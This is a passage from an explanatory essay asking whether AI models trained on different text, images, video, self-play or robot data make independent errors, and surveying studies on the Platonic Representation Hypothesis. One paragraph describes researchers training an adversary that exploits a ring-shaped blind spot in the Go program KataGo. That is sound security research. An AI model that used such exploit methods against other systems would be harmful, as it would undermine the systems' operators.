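Using a different language changes the training text without removing a century of knowledge. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models of 310 million weights each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages (Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German). All the models had the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe.

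The question was whether the second language changed how a model represents English concepts. A wedding dress, for example, might lie closer to "red" in a model that also learned Chinese. The researchers measured this in three steps:

1. They rotated one model's representations so that 3,000 common English words matched the other model's as closely as possible.
2. They took 1,000 other English concepts and found where each model placed them along 50 lines, such as the one from "red" to "white".
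3. They averaged the distance between the two models' placements and subtracted the average distance between English-only models that differed only in their random seed.

A positive result means that the second language changed the placements more than chance variation in training did. The result was positive in all 32 comparisons, one for each language under each of four sets of conditions, although some of the individual estimates were uncertain. In the strictest comparison, both models were trained on the same amount of English from different documents, and the median excess was 0.18. When they were trained on the same English documents, it was 0.16. As in the Shakespeare experiment, using different documents of the same kind seems to have mattered little.

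The effect is real, but it's hard to tell how much independence it adds. The distances have no natural scale, so it isn't clear whether 0.18 is a lot. The 25 concepts closest to each concept changed hardly more than they did between random seeds. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only one model per added language for each set of conditions. They didn't test what the models write, and a model could place a wedding dress nearer to red but still give the same wrong date for a bridge as other models.

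Models built for another language may not be independent of existing ones. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared them with two modern Polish models. The stronger modern model, Bielik, is Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with further training on Polish.

Kocur's own models were trained from scratch, and their training text clearly shaped their predictions. On period writing they hadn't trained on, the largest scored 1.15 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Bielik, which has about four times as many weights, scored 1.57. The largest Kocur model's predictions were also much worse for words from after 1918 than for words from the period, by about 3.1 bits per byte. The modern models showed no such gap. Like the HellaSwag results, this shows that different text gives a model different weak points, but not whether the models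 would get the same facts wrong.

Models from Chinese companies also learn from a great deal of English and, if the US accusations are right, some learned from the answers of Claude and GPT, so they are a poor test of how much independence Chinese text adds. Kohli's nine judges included Qwen and DeepSeek models, and the panel was still worth only about two independent ones. A better test would compare two matched models, one trained only on Chinese and the other only on English, on the same factual questions in translation.

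### How separate is old or foreign text?

For mistakes first made after 1930, talkie's base version is an almost fully separate source. Unless later text leaked into its training data, it can't have learned a recent misprint, an error from a rival's model or a false claim from an AI-written web page. If several modern models agree on a claim about the 19th century, support from talkie's base version is evidence that the claim isn't a recent invention.

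Training on different text offers less protection against older mistakes. The myth that medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat was popular in 19th-century books and is still common on the web. Modern authors quote old books, and websites host many of them in full, so the twins' training texts have more sources in common than their dates suggest.

Translation links languages in the same way. Of the 2,714 literary works in the cleaner part of Kocur's corpus, 696 are translations, although these make up only 0.3% of the whole corpus. A mistake in a French encyclopedia can reach a Polish model through a translation or a Polish author who read the original. People in every period and country also have similar senses and memories, so they may make some of the same mistakes without copying anyone.

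Other mistakes come from the beliefs of the period. In 1930, biologists generally thought that human cells had 48 chromosomes, and they didn't find the correct number, 46, until 1956. A vintage model that answers 48 disagrees with every good modern model, which makes its errors less correlated with theirs but doesn't make it a useful check.

The low accuracy of vintage models can easily cancel the benefit of their separate training text. Suppose two modern models each accept 10% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.5. Replacing one of them with a vintage model that accepts 35% would make the pair less likely to accept the same false claim only if the correlation fell below about 0.14.

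Nobody seems to have published the error correlation between talkie and its twin, and it can't be calculated from their accuracies alone. If talkie got 50% of the questions wrong and its twin got 40% wrong, both could be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 40% of the questions, with 20% expected if their errors were independent. Measuring the correlation should be fairly easy, since the project provides the twin specifically for controlled comparisons on talkie-lm, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

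The questions would have to be answerable by a well-read person in 1930. The result would also need to be compared with the error correlation between the web-trained twin and a second copy trained on the same web pages with a different random seed. If, for example, errors correlated at 0.6 between the two web-trained copies and at 0.55 between talkie and its twin, replacing all the training text would have added very little independence.

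## The case that models agree because they learn the same world

If a model trained on text from before 1931 made many of the same mistakes as its web-trained twin, shared text would be only one possible reason. Another could be that both models learned from descriptions of the same world. Two surveyors who have never met will draw much the same coastline for Iceland because they are measuring the same island. Some researchers think that AI models resemble each other for this reason, and that the resemblance will grow as models improve.

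### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the objects outside only by their shadows on a wall. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a network that learns from enough of either comes to represent the world that produced them.

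Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to represent the world in similar ways. First, a network that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its data than one that does a single task. A network can tell day from night by a picture's brightness alone, but if it must also name the animals, count them and judge their distances, it needs something closer to a description of the scene. Second, larger networks can reach more of the possible solutions, so if one solution is best, they are more likely to come near it. Third, training favours simple solutions over needlessly complicated ones, which narrows the choice further.

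They also prove a version of the claim for an idealized world. Take a model that learns which things tend to occur together. With enough training, the similarity it gives to two things a and b becomes, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur close together in time, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If bread and butter each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, they meet 50 times as often as chance would predict, and their similarity is log 50, or about 3.9. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a model of pictures and a model of sentences arrive at the same similarities.

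Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. A photograph has many possible captions, and part of what it shows never gets into words. Huh and colleagues accept this, and doubt that language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse or that a picture can convey a belief in free speech. They suggest that two models can align only to the extent that their data contain the same information. Still, when they arranged colours by how often those colours occur together in photographs, the layout roughly matched one learned from text, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

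### What would follow if it is right

If the hypothesis is right, models trained on entirely different text would still agree, and their agreement would be evidence of truth, as when two astronomers in different countries report the same new comet. Huh and colleagues compare their idea to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer to the truth over time. They expect larger models to make fewer false statements if the training data record the world fully enough.

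Learning about the same world can correct a mistake only where a model has other evidence about the same fact. For many facts, the data don't provide any. Photographs of a bridge, for example, rarely show when it opened, so they can't correct a misprinted date that every text repeats.

Even models that learned separately from the world could make the same mistakes, so error independence would still have to be measured on answers.

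### Comparing an image model with a language model

When models trained on the same data grow more alike, they may only be learning that dataset's quirks. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that similarity between models trained on entirely different kinds of data would be stronger evidence that they learn the same world. Huh and colleagues therefore compared language models with image models.

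Image models and language models produce lists of numbers that differ in length and have unrelated meanings, so researchers can't compare the lists directly. The mutual nearest-neighbour score instead compares which items each model places close together. Researchers give the image model a set of pictures and the language model the matching captions. For each item, they find the k nearest other items in each model and count how many are the same. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that the two models share.

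Here is an invented example with five captioned pictures and k = 2:

| Item | Nearest two in the image model | Nearest two in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, car | ½ |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Car | truck, wolf | truck, dog | ½ |
| Truck | car, wolf | car, dog | ½ |

The score is 3.5/5, or 0.7. Two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average, because each item has only four possible neighbours and each model picks two of them. Small sets also force poor matches. Here, at least one of the car's two neighbours must be an animal, because the truck is the only other vehicle.

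Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10, so the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher against the image models, including DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures without any text. Scores were higher still for CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures. In a separate test, more detailed captions also raised the scores.

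Huh and colleagues also compared 78 image models with each other. They found that the models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed both from the strong ones and from each other.

However, the scores between image and language models reached only 0.16, which means the models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

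### Correcting for width and depth

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the length of the list of numbers that encodes each item. When the lists are long and there are few items, unrelated sets of representations share many patterns by chance. The chance level of CKA, the score from the Shakespeare experiment, grows roughly with the width divided by the number of items. In this comparison, some lists had eight times as many numbers as there were items.

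Deeper networks also have more chances to match by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and found the best match between layers again. They repeated this many times and set the zero of the scale at a level that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. A score of 1 still meant perfect similarity. They then calculated how closely each score followed the language models' ability:

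| Score | What it compares | Correlation with ability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall arrangement of all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall arrangement of all items | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After the correction, the global scores no longer rose systematically with model size, but better language models still shared more neighbours with image models. The exact distances to those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models come to agree on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement. They say this refines the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

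### Broad categories without fine detail

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether even shared neighbours are strong evidence that models agree. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be whatever vehicles the set contains, and any competent model will find them. With millions of pictures, an image model can find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make of car, so their neighbours differ even though both choices are sensible.

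Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set from 1,024 items to 15 million. The score between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the size of the set can't explain the drop by itself. When the researchers instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of all items, the score between image and language models hardly changed as the set grew. Ten neighbours was about 1% of the original set, so the original study had also measured broad similarity.

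A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items, so the two models clearly have something in common. But if their representations were the same, they would agree on close neighbours as well as distant ones.

Short captions could explain the gap between image and language models, since a language model can't represent a car's pose if the caption never mentions it. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories. Longer captions increased agreement between the models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. The researchers then measured how similarly two models rank the distances between all pairs of pictures. Agreement between an image model and a language model was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two image models.

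One result fits their account less well. With long captions generated by Gemini, agreement between image and language models within single ImageNet categories reached 77% to 85% of the level for two image models, so the two kinds of model do seem to share some fine detail. But Gemini was trained on both pictures and text, and it determined which details went into the captions.

The tendency of more capable language models to align more closely with image models also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many newer than those in the original study. Models that beat the original study's best on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic did not align correspondingly better with DINOv2, an image model. The trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text. Keeping the image model fixed may have limited the alignment scores, although they levelled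 off in the same way with all four sizes of DINOv2.

For anyone using agreement between models as evidence, fine details matter most. Knowing that models share the same broad categories doesn't help settle which year a particular bridge opened.

### The defenders' replies

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the split between local and global similarity is misleading. The nearest-neighbour score uses only close items and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA uses all items and depends on numerical similarities. Gröger and colleagues' results could therefore come from either difference.

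To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global score that ignores distances. For each model, they linked all 1,024 items into one network with the shortest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree. The score is the share of the 1,023 links that two models' trees have in common. After Gröger and colleagues' correction, all 204 pairs of image and language models scored above chance, and larger models generally scored higher. So models seem to converge on which items are related across the whole set as well as locally.

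They then required the distances to match too. When a 1% difference between the two models' distances cut a link's weight to 37%, only 5.8% of the local score and 5.5% of the global score remained. With ten times the tolerance, 39% and 35% remained. As the rules became stricter, the scores rose less with model size. You et al. conclude that models converge much more on which items are related (structure) than on how far apart they are (geometry).

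This is a good answer to Gröger and colleagues, but the global score is not fully separate from the local one. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour (if no two distances are equal), and those links make up at least half the tree. This helps explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. The study also used the original 1,024 items, so it doesn't address the objection that small sets can show only broad categories.

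Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain why models could agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their account, a representation is roughly a sum of the item's attributes. Dogs and wolves, for example, are both furry, four-legged animals. Different models weight these attributes differently, which changes the distances, but items that share many attributes stay close in every model. When the researchers broke representations down into such features, image and language models usually became more alike.

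They also found that language models agree more about common words than about rare ones, and they attribute the difference to noise from scarce data. On this view, models should become more alike as they learn from more data. But common words also appear more often in the text the models share, so the shared-text explanation predicts the same result.

Phillip Isola, senior author on the paper that proposed the original hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that cases where models converge are more compelling than cases where they may not, because science looks for universals. That is a reasonable way to look for a general law of learning, but someone deciding whether to trust two models on a particular question also needs to know about the exceptions.

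### Untrained networks can look alike

Two networks can have a high similarity score without having learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 questions to 14 language models and to untrained versions with random weights. The untrained networks had a mean similarity (CKA) of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. They also had a higher nearest-neighbour score, 0.592 compared with 0.435.

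Even a network with random weights tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so two such networks can both place questions with similar wording close together. Transformers also process text in much the same way before any training. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

A score of 0.8 between two trained language models therefore means little until someone has measured untrained ones. The pairs of Shakespeare models with no passages in common scored about 0.80, but part of that may come from their identical architecture. Shuffling the items, as Gröger and colleagues did, wouldn't correct for this similarity, because it arises when both networks receive the same question, and shuffling matches up different questions.

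The conclusion drawn from this result could depend on which layers the researchers compare. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for the trained models' middle layers, which is higher than the untrained figure, but only 0.274 for the layers after the point where a simple classifier can begin to predict whether the answer will be right. The result also has little bearing on image and language models. They receive different inputs, pictures and captions, so there is no obvious reason for them to agree when their weights are random.

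Usama and Chang also found that trained models' representations were more alike on questions that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with a similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. If similar representations were a sign of understanding the world, models should usually be more alike on the questions they get right, as they were in mathematics.

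Landau and Keren (2026) raise a related objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, drawing on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If dogs set off an internal state, and a horse in poor light sets it off too, the correlation doesn't settle whether the state stands for dogs or for anything that looks like a dog in poor light. Two networks could have matching states and share the same confusion. Landau and Keren think the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that models trained on different kinds of data align, but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

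### Galaxies and atoms

Captions are a weak point in all the comparisons between pictures and text, because a person or a model wrote them to match the pictures. Astronomy avoids this problem because different instruments record the same galaxies and known physics connects the records, so *The Platonic Universe* (2025) proposed using astronomy to test the hypothesis.

Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, ran such a test with 36 networks and four sets of paired observations. Most comparisons used images of the same galaxies from two telescopes, and one set paired images with spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. In all 139 comparisons, the two kinds of observation shared more neighbours than expected by chance in at least one layer. Under the hypothesis, this overlap should be greater in larger networks,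 but it was not.

The researchers then tested whether the shared arrangement carried physical information from one telescope to another. They fitted a simple formula to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance, from a network's representations of one telescope's images. On images from the same telescope, the formula explained about half the variation in redshift. On images from the other telescope, it did worse than guessing the average for all 31 networks in that comparison. Two representations can therefore group the same galaxies together but need different formulas to predict the same property.

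This test is limited as evidence about independence because, where both observations were images, it compared one network's representations of two views rather than two separately trained networks. In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) combined the representations of 22 networks from eight families. The combination beat every individual network on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' properties and shapes, and performance rose as they added networks and architectures. If the networks had already converged on one representation, combining them would have gained nothing. The gain is consistent with each network having a noisy view of the same galaxies, with part of the noise specific to that network.

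A case from chemistry is more favourable to the hypothesis. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven independently developed models that predict how atoms interact. The models differed in design and training, but they arranged atomic environments in very similar ways and preserved trends from the periodic table. Such models usually learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, so human writing can't explain the similarity. But many developers use the same public databases of calculations, so their models can learn the same approximations.

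### Who chose the pictures

A rival explanation is that image and language models are similar because both learn from what interests people. People decide what to photograph, how to frame it and which pictures to put online, and they write about much the same things. They photograph and write about birthdays, for example, so cakes often appear with candles in both pictures and text, and both kinds of model could learn to associate cakes with candles for that reason. On this account, people are a common source for both models even when the image model is trained without text.

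The training data give this some support. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, also learned without text. It was trained on 1.7 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, according to Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. Instagram users chose their subjects, moderators removed harmful content, and the developers then kept about a tenth of the remaining pool.

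Raugel and colleagues also tested how much the choice of pictures matters. They trained three copies of one network on 10 million images each, using ordinary photographs for one, satellite images for another, and microscope images of cells for the third. They compared the networks' representations with recordings of people's brain activity, and the network trained on ordinary photographs was the most similar. But the people were also viewing ordinary photographs during the recordings, which gave that network an advantage. Comparing the same three networks with language models would test the rival explanation more directly.

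Selection also affects the test sets. Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, pointed out to Quanta that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain similar information by design. In daily life, people often talk about things that are not in front of them. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) found that what young children see and hear matches much less often than pictures and captions do in machine-learning datasets. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) reports the same contrast for recordings from head-mounted cameras, with differences of orders of magnitude. Tests on captioned pictures therefore use unusually well-matched material, and their scores probably overstate how much sight and language have in common.

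But human selection can't easily explain all of the agreement. A photographer chooses to take a picture of a wolf, but doesn't choose how much the wolf looks like a dog. The atom models also agree, and they learn without any photographs. Both explanations may be partly right. Models may place wolves near dogs because the animals really are alike, and cakes near candles because people put them together. The measurements so far don't show how much each contributes.

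The two kinds of common source also cause different mistakes. If people mostly photograph bridges in fine weather, an image model may underestimate how often it rains on them, and a language model trained on travel writing may do the same. But a model trained only on photographs has no sentences to copy, so it is much less likely to repeat an encyclopedia's misprint of the year a bridge opened, and it usually can't give the correct year either.

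## The case that learning without text, or through a body, gives independence

Some researchers want AI to learn less from text and more from cameras, from trial and error, or through a robot's body. A capable system that learned nothing from text could check a language model's answers without having inherited the model's mistakes.

### Learning from consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the best-known version of the argument. David Silver led the development of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, and Richard Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation alone probably can't take AI far beyond what people already know, because human text doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. They want AI agents to act in the world for long periods, observe what happens, and learn from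 rewards that depend on the results. For example, a health assistant's reward could depend on its user's resting heart rate and sleep. If an expert instead rates the advice before anyone follows it, the assistant can learn only what the expert already believes.

They also imagine AIs trained on human reasoning from earlier times. One trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They note that people got past such ideas by testing them, and warn that an AI that can't do the same will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

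In the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed that machines should learn how the world works mostly by watching it, as infants do, and then use what they have learned to predict the results of possible actions. In 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which at 20 megabytes a second comes to roughly 10^15 bytes, compared with 2 × 10^13 for the text. But most of what a child sees changes little from one second to the next, so the byte count is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from it.

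These arguments are mainly about capability, which is a separate question from whether such learning makes a system independent of human text. A robot that learned everything by trial and error might be an independent source even if it were far less capable than a chatbot. A chatbot that practised for years in a laboratory might become more capable than any scientist and still repeat a misprinted date for a bridge from its training text.

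Experience corrects an inherited mistake only if acting on the mistake has consequences the system can observe. Suppose a language model has learned the wrong melting point for a compound and then controls a laboratory robot that heats samples of it. The samples melt when the model doesn't expect them to, the experiments fail, and further training can correct the error. If the model has also learned the wrong opening date for a bridge, that error stays, because nothing the robot does depends on the date. Inherited beliefs also affect what a system tries. If the text it learned from wrongly describes the compound as insoluble in water, the robot may never put it in water and discover that it dissolves.

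Silver and Sutton don't treat experience and human data as opposites. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. The human proofs are only 0.1% of these, but they came first and influenced what the program tried next.

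Their other example from mathematics, a DeepSeek model that improved its reasoning through rewards, also started as a language model trained on text. So did the models in *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper on training a model with problems it sets for itself. Although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "zero data", the researchers started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company pursuing learning from experience, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

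### Games learned without human players

AlphaZero is a cleaner case, because it had no human games to learn from. DeepMind gave it the rules and a network with random weights. For each position, the network estimates who will win and gives a probability for each move. A search procedure uses these to look several moves ahead, and it usually chooses better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the result of the game, and the improved network plays the next games. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

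AlphaZero's developers also looked at the 12 openings most common in human games, and found that AlphaZero came to play each of them frequently during training. It can't have copied them, so the rules of chess must favour them. Two learners with no common source can therefore agree because they faced the same problem, as the view in the previous section predicts. Chess players have relied on these openings for generations, and AlphaZero's games are separate evidence that the openings are sound. A chatbot's recommendation of the same openings adds almost no evidence, since it learned them from chess books and websites.

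AlphaZero's play was also partly unfamiliar. Silver and Sutton write that it found fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go and changed how people play. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues studied its chess network and could predict many human concepts, such as king safety, from its representations. They also found that its opening play developed differently from that of humans. In early recorded games, people nearly always moved the king's pawn first, and other first moves became popular later, whereas AlphaZero started by trying everything and then narrowed its choices. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted ideas from AlphaZero that seemed to be missing from human games and used example positions to teach them to four grandmasters, who then solved more positions of that kind than before.

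An experiment with AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned only Go, shows that a program can play less like people without playing worse. The developers trained a second network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played much worse.

Self-play can make a program independent of people's games without making it independent of other self-play programs. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues searched for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing itself and is far stronger than any person. They found that it badly misjudges certain groups of stones that form a ring, and trained an opponent that used this flaw to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The same method sometimes worked against Leela Zero, a separately trained self-play program. One of the researchers,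 a strong amateur, learned to beat both programs this way without a computer's help. In a follow-up, the group changed KataGo's architecture and still found ways to beat it.

These programs learned the same game by the same training method, without human text. A person watching the board can often see a danger that both programs miss, so in these positions a good amateur is a better check on KataGo than another superhuman program is.

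Unlike most subjects, games have rules that define every position and determine who has won, so a program can generate all the evidence it needs by playing against itself. It couldn't learn that way when a bridge opened or whether a drug causes headaches.

### Learning from video

Video contains evidence about the real world, and a system can learn from it without captions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network from LeCun's former laboratory at Meta. The network learns by predicting a representation of the hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. It doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. The survey *World Models* (2026) puts the network's training data at over a million hours of internet video.

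This stage used no text directly, but text had already influenced which videos the network learned from. One collection, HowTo100M, came from searching YouTube for tasks listed on the website WikiHow. In another, Something-Something, people filmed themselves acting out written descriptions such as "pushing something off something". Meta's researchers also filtered the largest collection, keeping clips that resembled those in smaller, labelled collections. Like people's choice of what to photograph, this selection could distort what the network learns, but it can't pass on a written claim.

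A video network depends more directly on human text when it is used to produce answers in words. To identify the action in a clip, researchers train a classifier on the network's representations, using labels that people chose. According to *World Models*, V-JEPA 2 identified 77.3% of the actions in the Something-Something dataset correctly this way. To answer questions about a video, the researchers connected the network to a language model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The network provides information about the video, but the language model processes the question and generates the answer. If the combined system and an ordinary Llama model give the same wrong explanation of why bread rises, the error may come entirely from Llama.

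VL-JEPA, a successor to V-JEPA 2 that Meta researchers described in December 2025, predicts the meaning of a text answer from a video and a question. It combines a V-JEPA 2 network with layers from Llama 3.2 and a text encoder from Google's Gemma family. It is more useful for answering questions than V-JEPA 2 alone, but less independent of other models.

V-JEPA 2 can also control a robot without using language. Researchers trained it further on 62 hours of robot arm recordings to predict what each movement would do. Given pictures of the goal and the steps towards it, the system predicts the results of different movements and picks the one that should bring the scene closest to the next picture. It worked on arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This is much nearer to what LeCun proposed, but very little of the training showed the consequences of a robot's movements, and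 people had steered those movements by remote control. There was about one hour of robot recordings for every 16,000 hours of internet video.

An experiment with the original V-JEPA is the best sign that video can supply something text-trained models lack. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed the model pairs of clips, one of which was physically impossible, for instance because an object vanished behind a screen. They counted the model as correct if its prediction error was higher for the impossible clip. It was right on 98% of pairs in one benchmark but did less well on two others. Models that combined vision with a language model, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, performed much closer to chance.

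This suggests that a video model can get questions right that a group of text-based models all get wrong. However, Garrido and colleagues had to ask the language models for a verdict in words, which may have been harder than registering surprise. The models are also old, and newer ones could do much better. The study compares accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the two kinds of model would make correlated errors on questions where both are reasonably accurate.

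### Where robot controllers come from

Many people see robots as the obvious example of systems that learn from the world. Most of the best-known general-purpose robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers made some leading controllers by further training existing models, which are listed in the table.

| Controller | Developer and date | What it started from |
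|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Stanford and others, 2024 | Meta's Llama 2, plus image networks |
| π0 and π0.5 | Physical Intelligence, 2024 and 2025 | Google's PaliGemma |
| π0.6 | Physical Intelligence, 2025 | Google's Gemma 3 |
| Helix | Figure, 2025 | An open vision-language model with 7 billion weights |
| GR00T N1 | Nvidia, 2025 | Nvidia's Eagle-2, which includes the language model SmolLM2 |
| Gemini Robotics and Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Google's Gemini |
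| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Google's Gemma |
| DreamZero | Nvidia, 2026 | Alibaba's Wan2.1, a video generator trained with captions |

Every controller in the table derives at least partly from a model trained on text. Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind are rivals, but PaliGemma contains a Gemma language model, and Google built Gemma with the research and technology behind Gemini. A factory that bought robots from both companies to guard against shared faults would have less variety than it seemed to.

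Google's documents describe fairly clearly what its robot models were built from. The technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) shows that robot-specific training started from Gemini 2.0, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes both models in the next version as built on the core Gemini family. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, lists a knowledge cutoff of October 2024, as developers normally do for chatbots. The smaller model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists images, text, and robot sensor and action data as its training material.

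Many robots now run two models at once. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that plans the steps, talks to people and tracks progress, and a vision-language-action model that moves the body. The reasoning model started from Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Even if someone trained the movement model from scratch, the plans would still come from a model derived from Gemini.

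*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the newest version, which appeared in November, as a vision-language-action model. Given its predecessors, it very probably started from Gemini too. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in a trial with Mercedes-Benz, the model controlled a humanoid's hands and arms while a reasoning model followed the workflow, and the robot picked and packed parts with 96% success. Google DeepMind credits another Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, with speeding up development by acting as a simulation engine. If the robot model trained on Argon's simulations, it did some of its practice in a world that another Gemini model generated.

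Further training on movements could in principle erase most of what a controller learned from text, but developers try to prevent this because they start from a text-trained model to use that knowledge. In 2023, Google's RT-2 could move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, although no robot had demonstrated that task, because it had learned from web data what Swift looked like. Physical Intelligence kept training π0.5 on web images with captions and questions alongside its robot data, and later found a way to stop the movement training from altering the language part of the network.

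A few robot controllers were trained from scratch. In 2023, Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced Diffusion Policy, which starts with a random sequence of movements and refines it step by step. In many of their experiments, all its weights started out random, and it learned a single task from camera images and demonstrations, with no text. Developers have also long trained walking controllers by trial and error in simulated landscapes. A controller for a four-legged robot may fall over immediately at first, then learn over millions of attempts to cross loose stones.

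Unlike Gemini Robotics, these controllers are separate from text, but they can do very little. A Diffusion Policy that learned to push a block into place can't fold a shirt, and neither it nor a walking controller can judge whether a claim is true. Developers tend to bring text back as soon as they want a robot to follow spoken or written requests. Physical Intelligence built a smaller comparison model, π0-small, that didn't start from a vision-language model. It performed worse than π0 and still used a pretrained language network to process its instructions. Octo, a 2024 controller whose main network was trained from scratch, also used a pretrained language network for this.

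Robots also inherit a lot from people without using text. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that someone usually operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. If every operator picks up a mug by the handle, robots from several companies may all fail on a mug whose handle has broken off. The article also mentions that Physical Intelligence's robots insert keys and spread peanut butter without force sensors, so even though they have bodies, they learned these tasks by vision rather than touch.

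### A general-purpose model in a humanoid body

The clearest evidence that a body doesn't remove a model's text ancestry comes from giving a body to an existing model. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an early example from September 2026. An OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt, the painting was very good.

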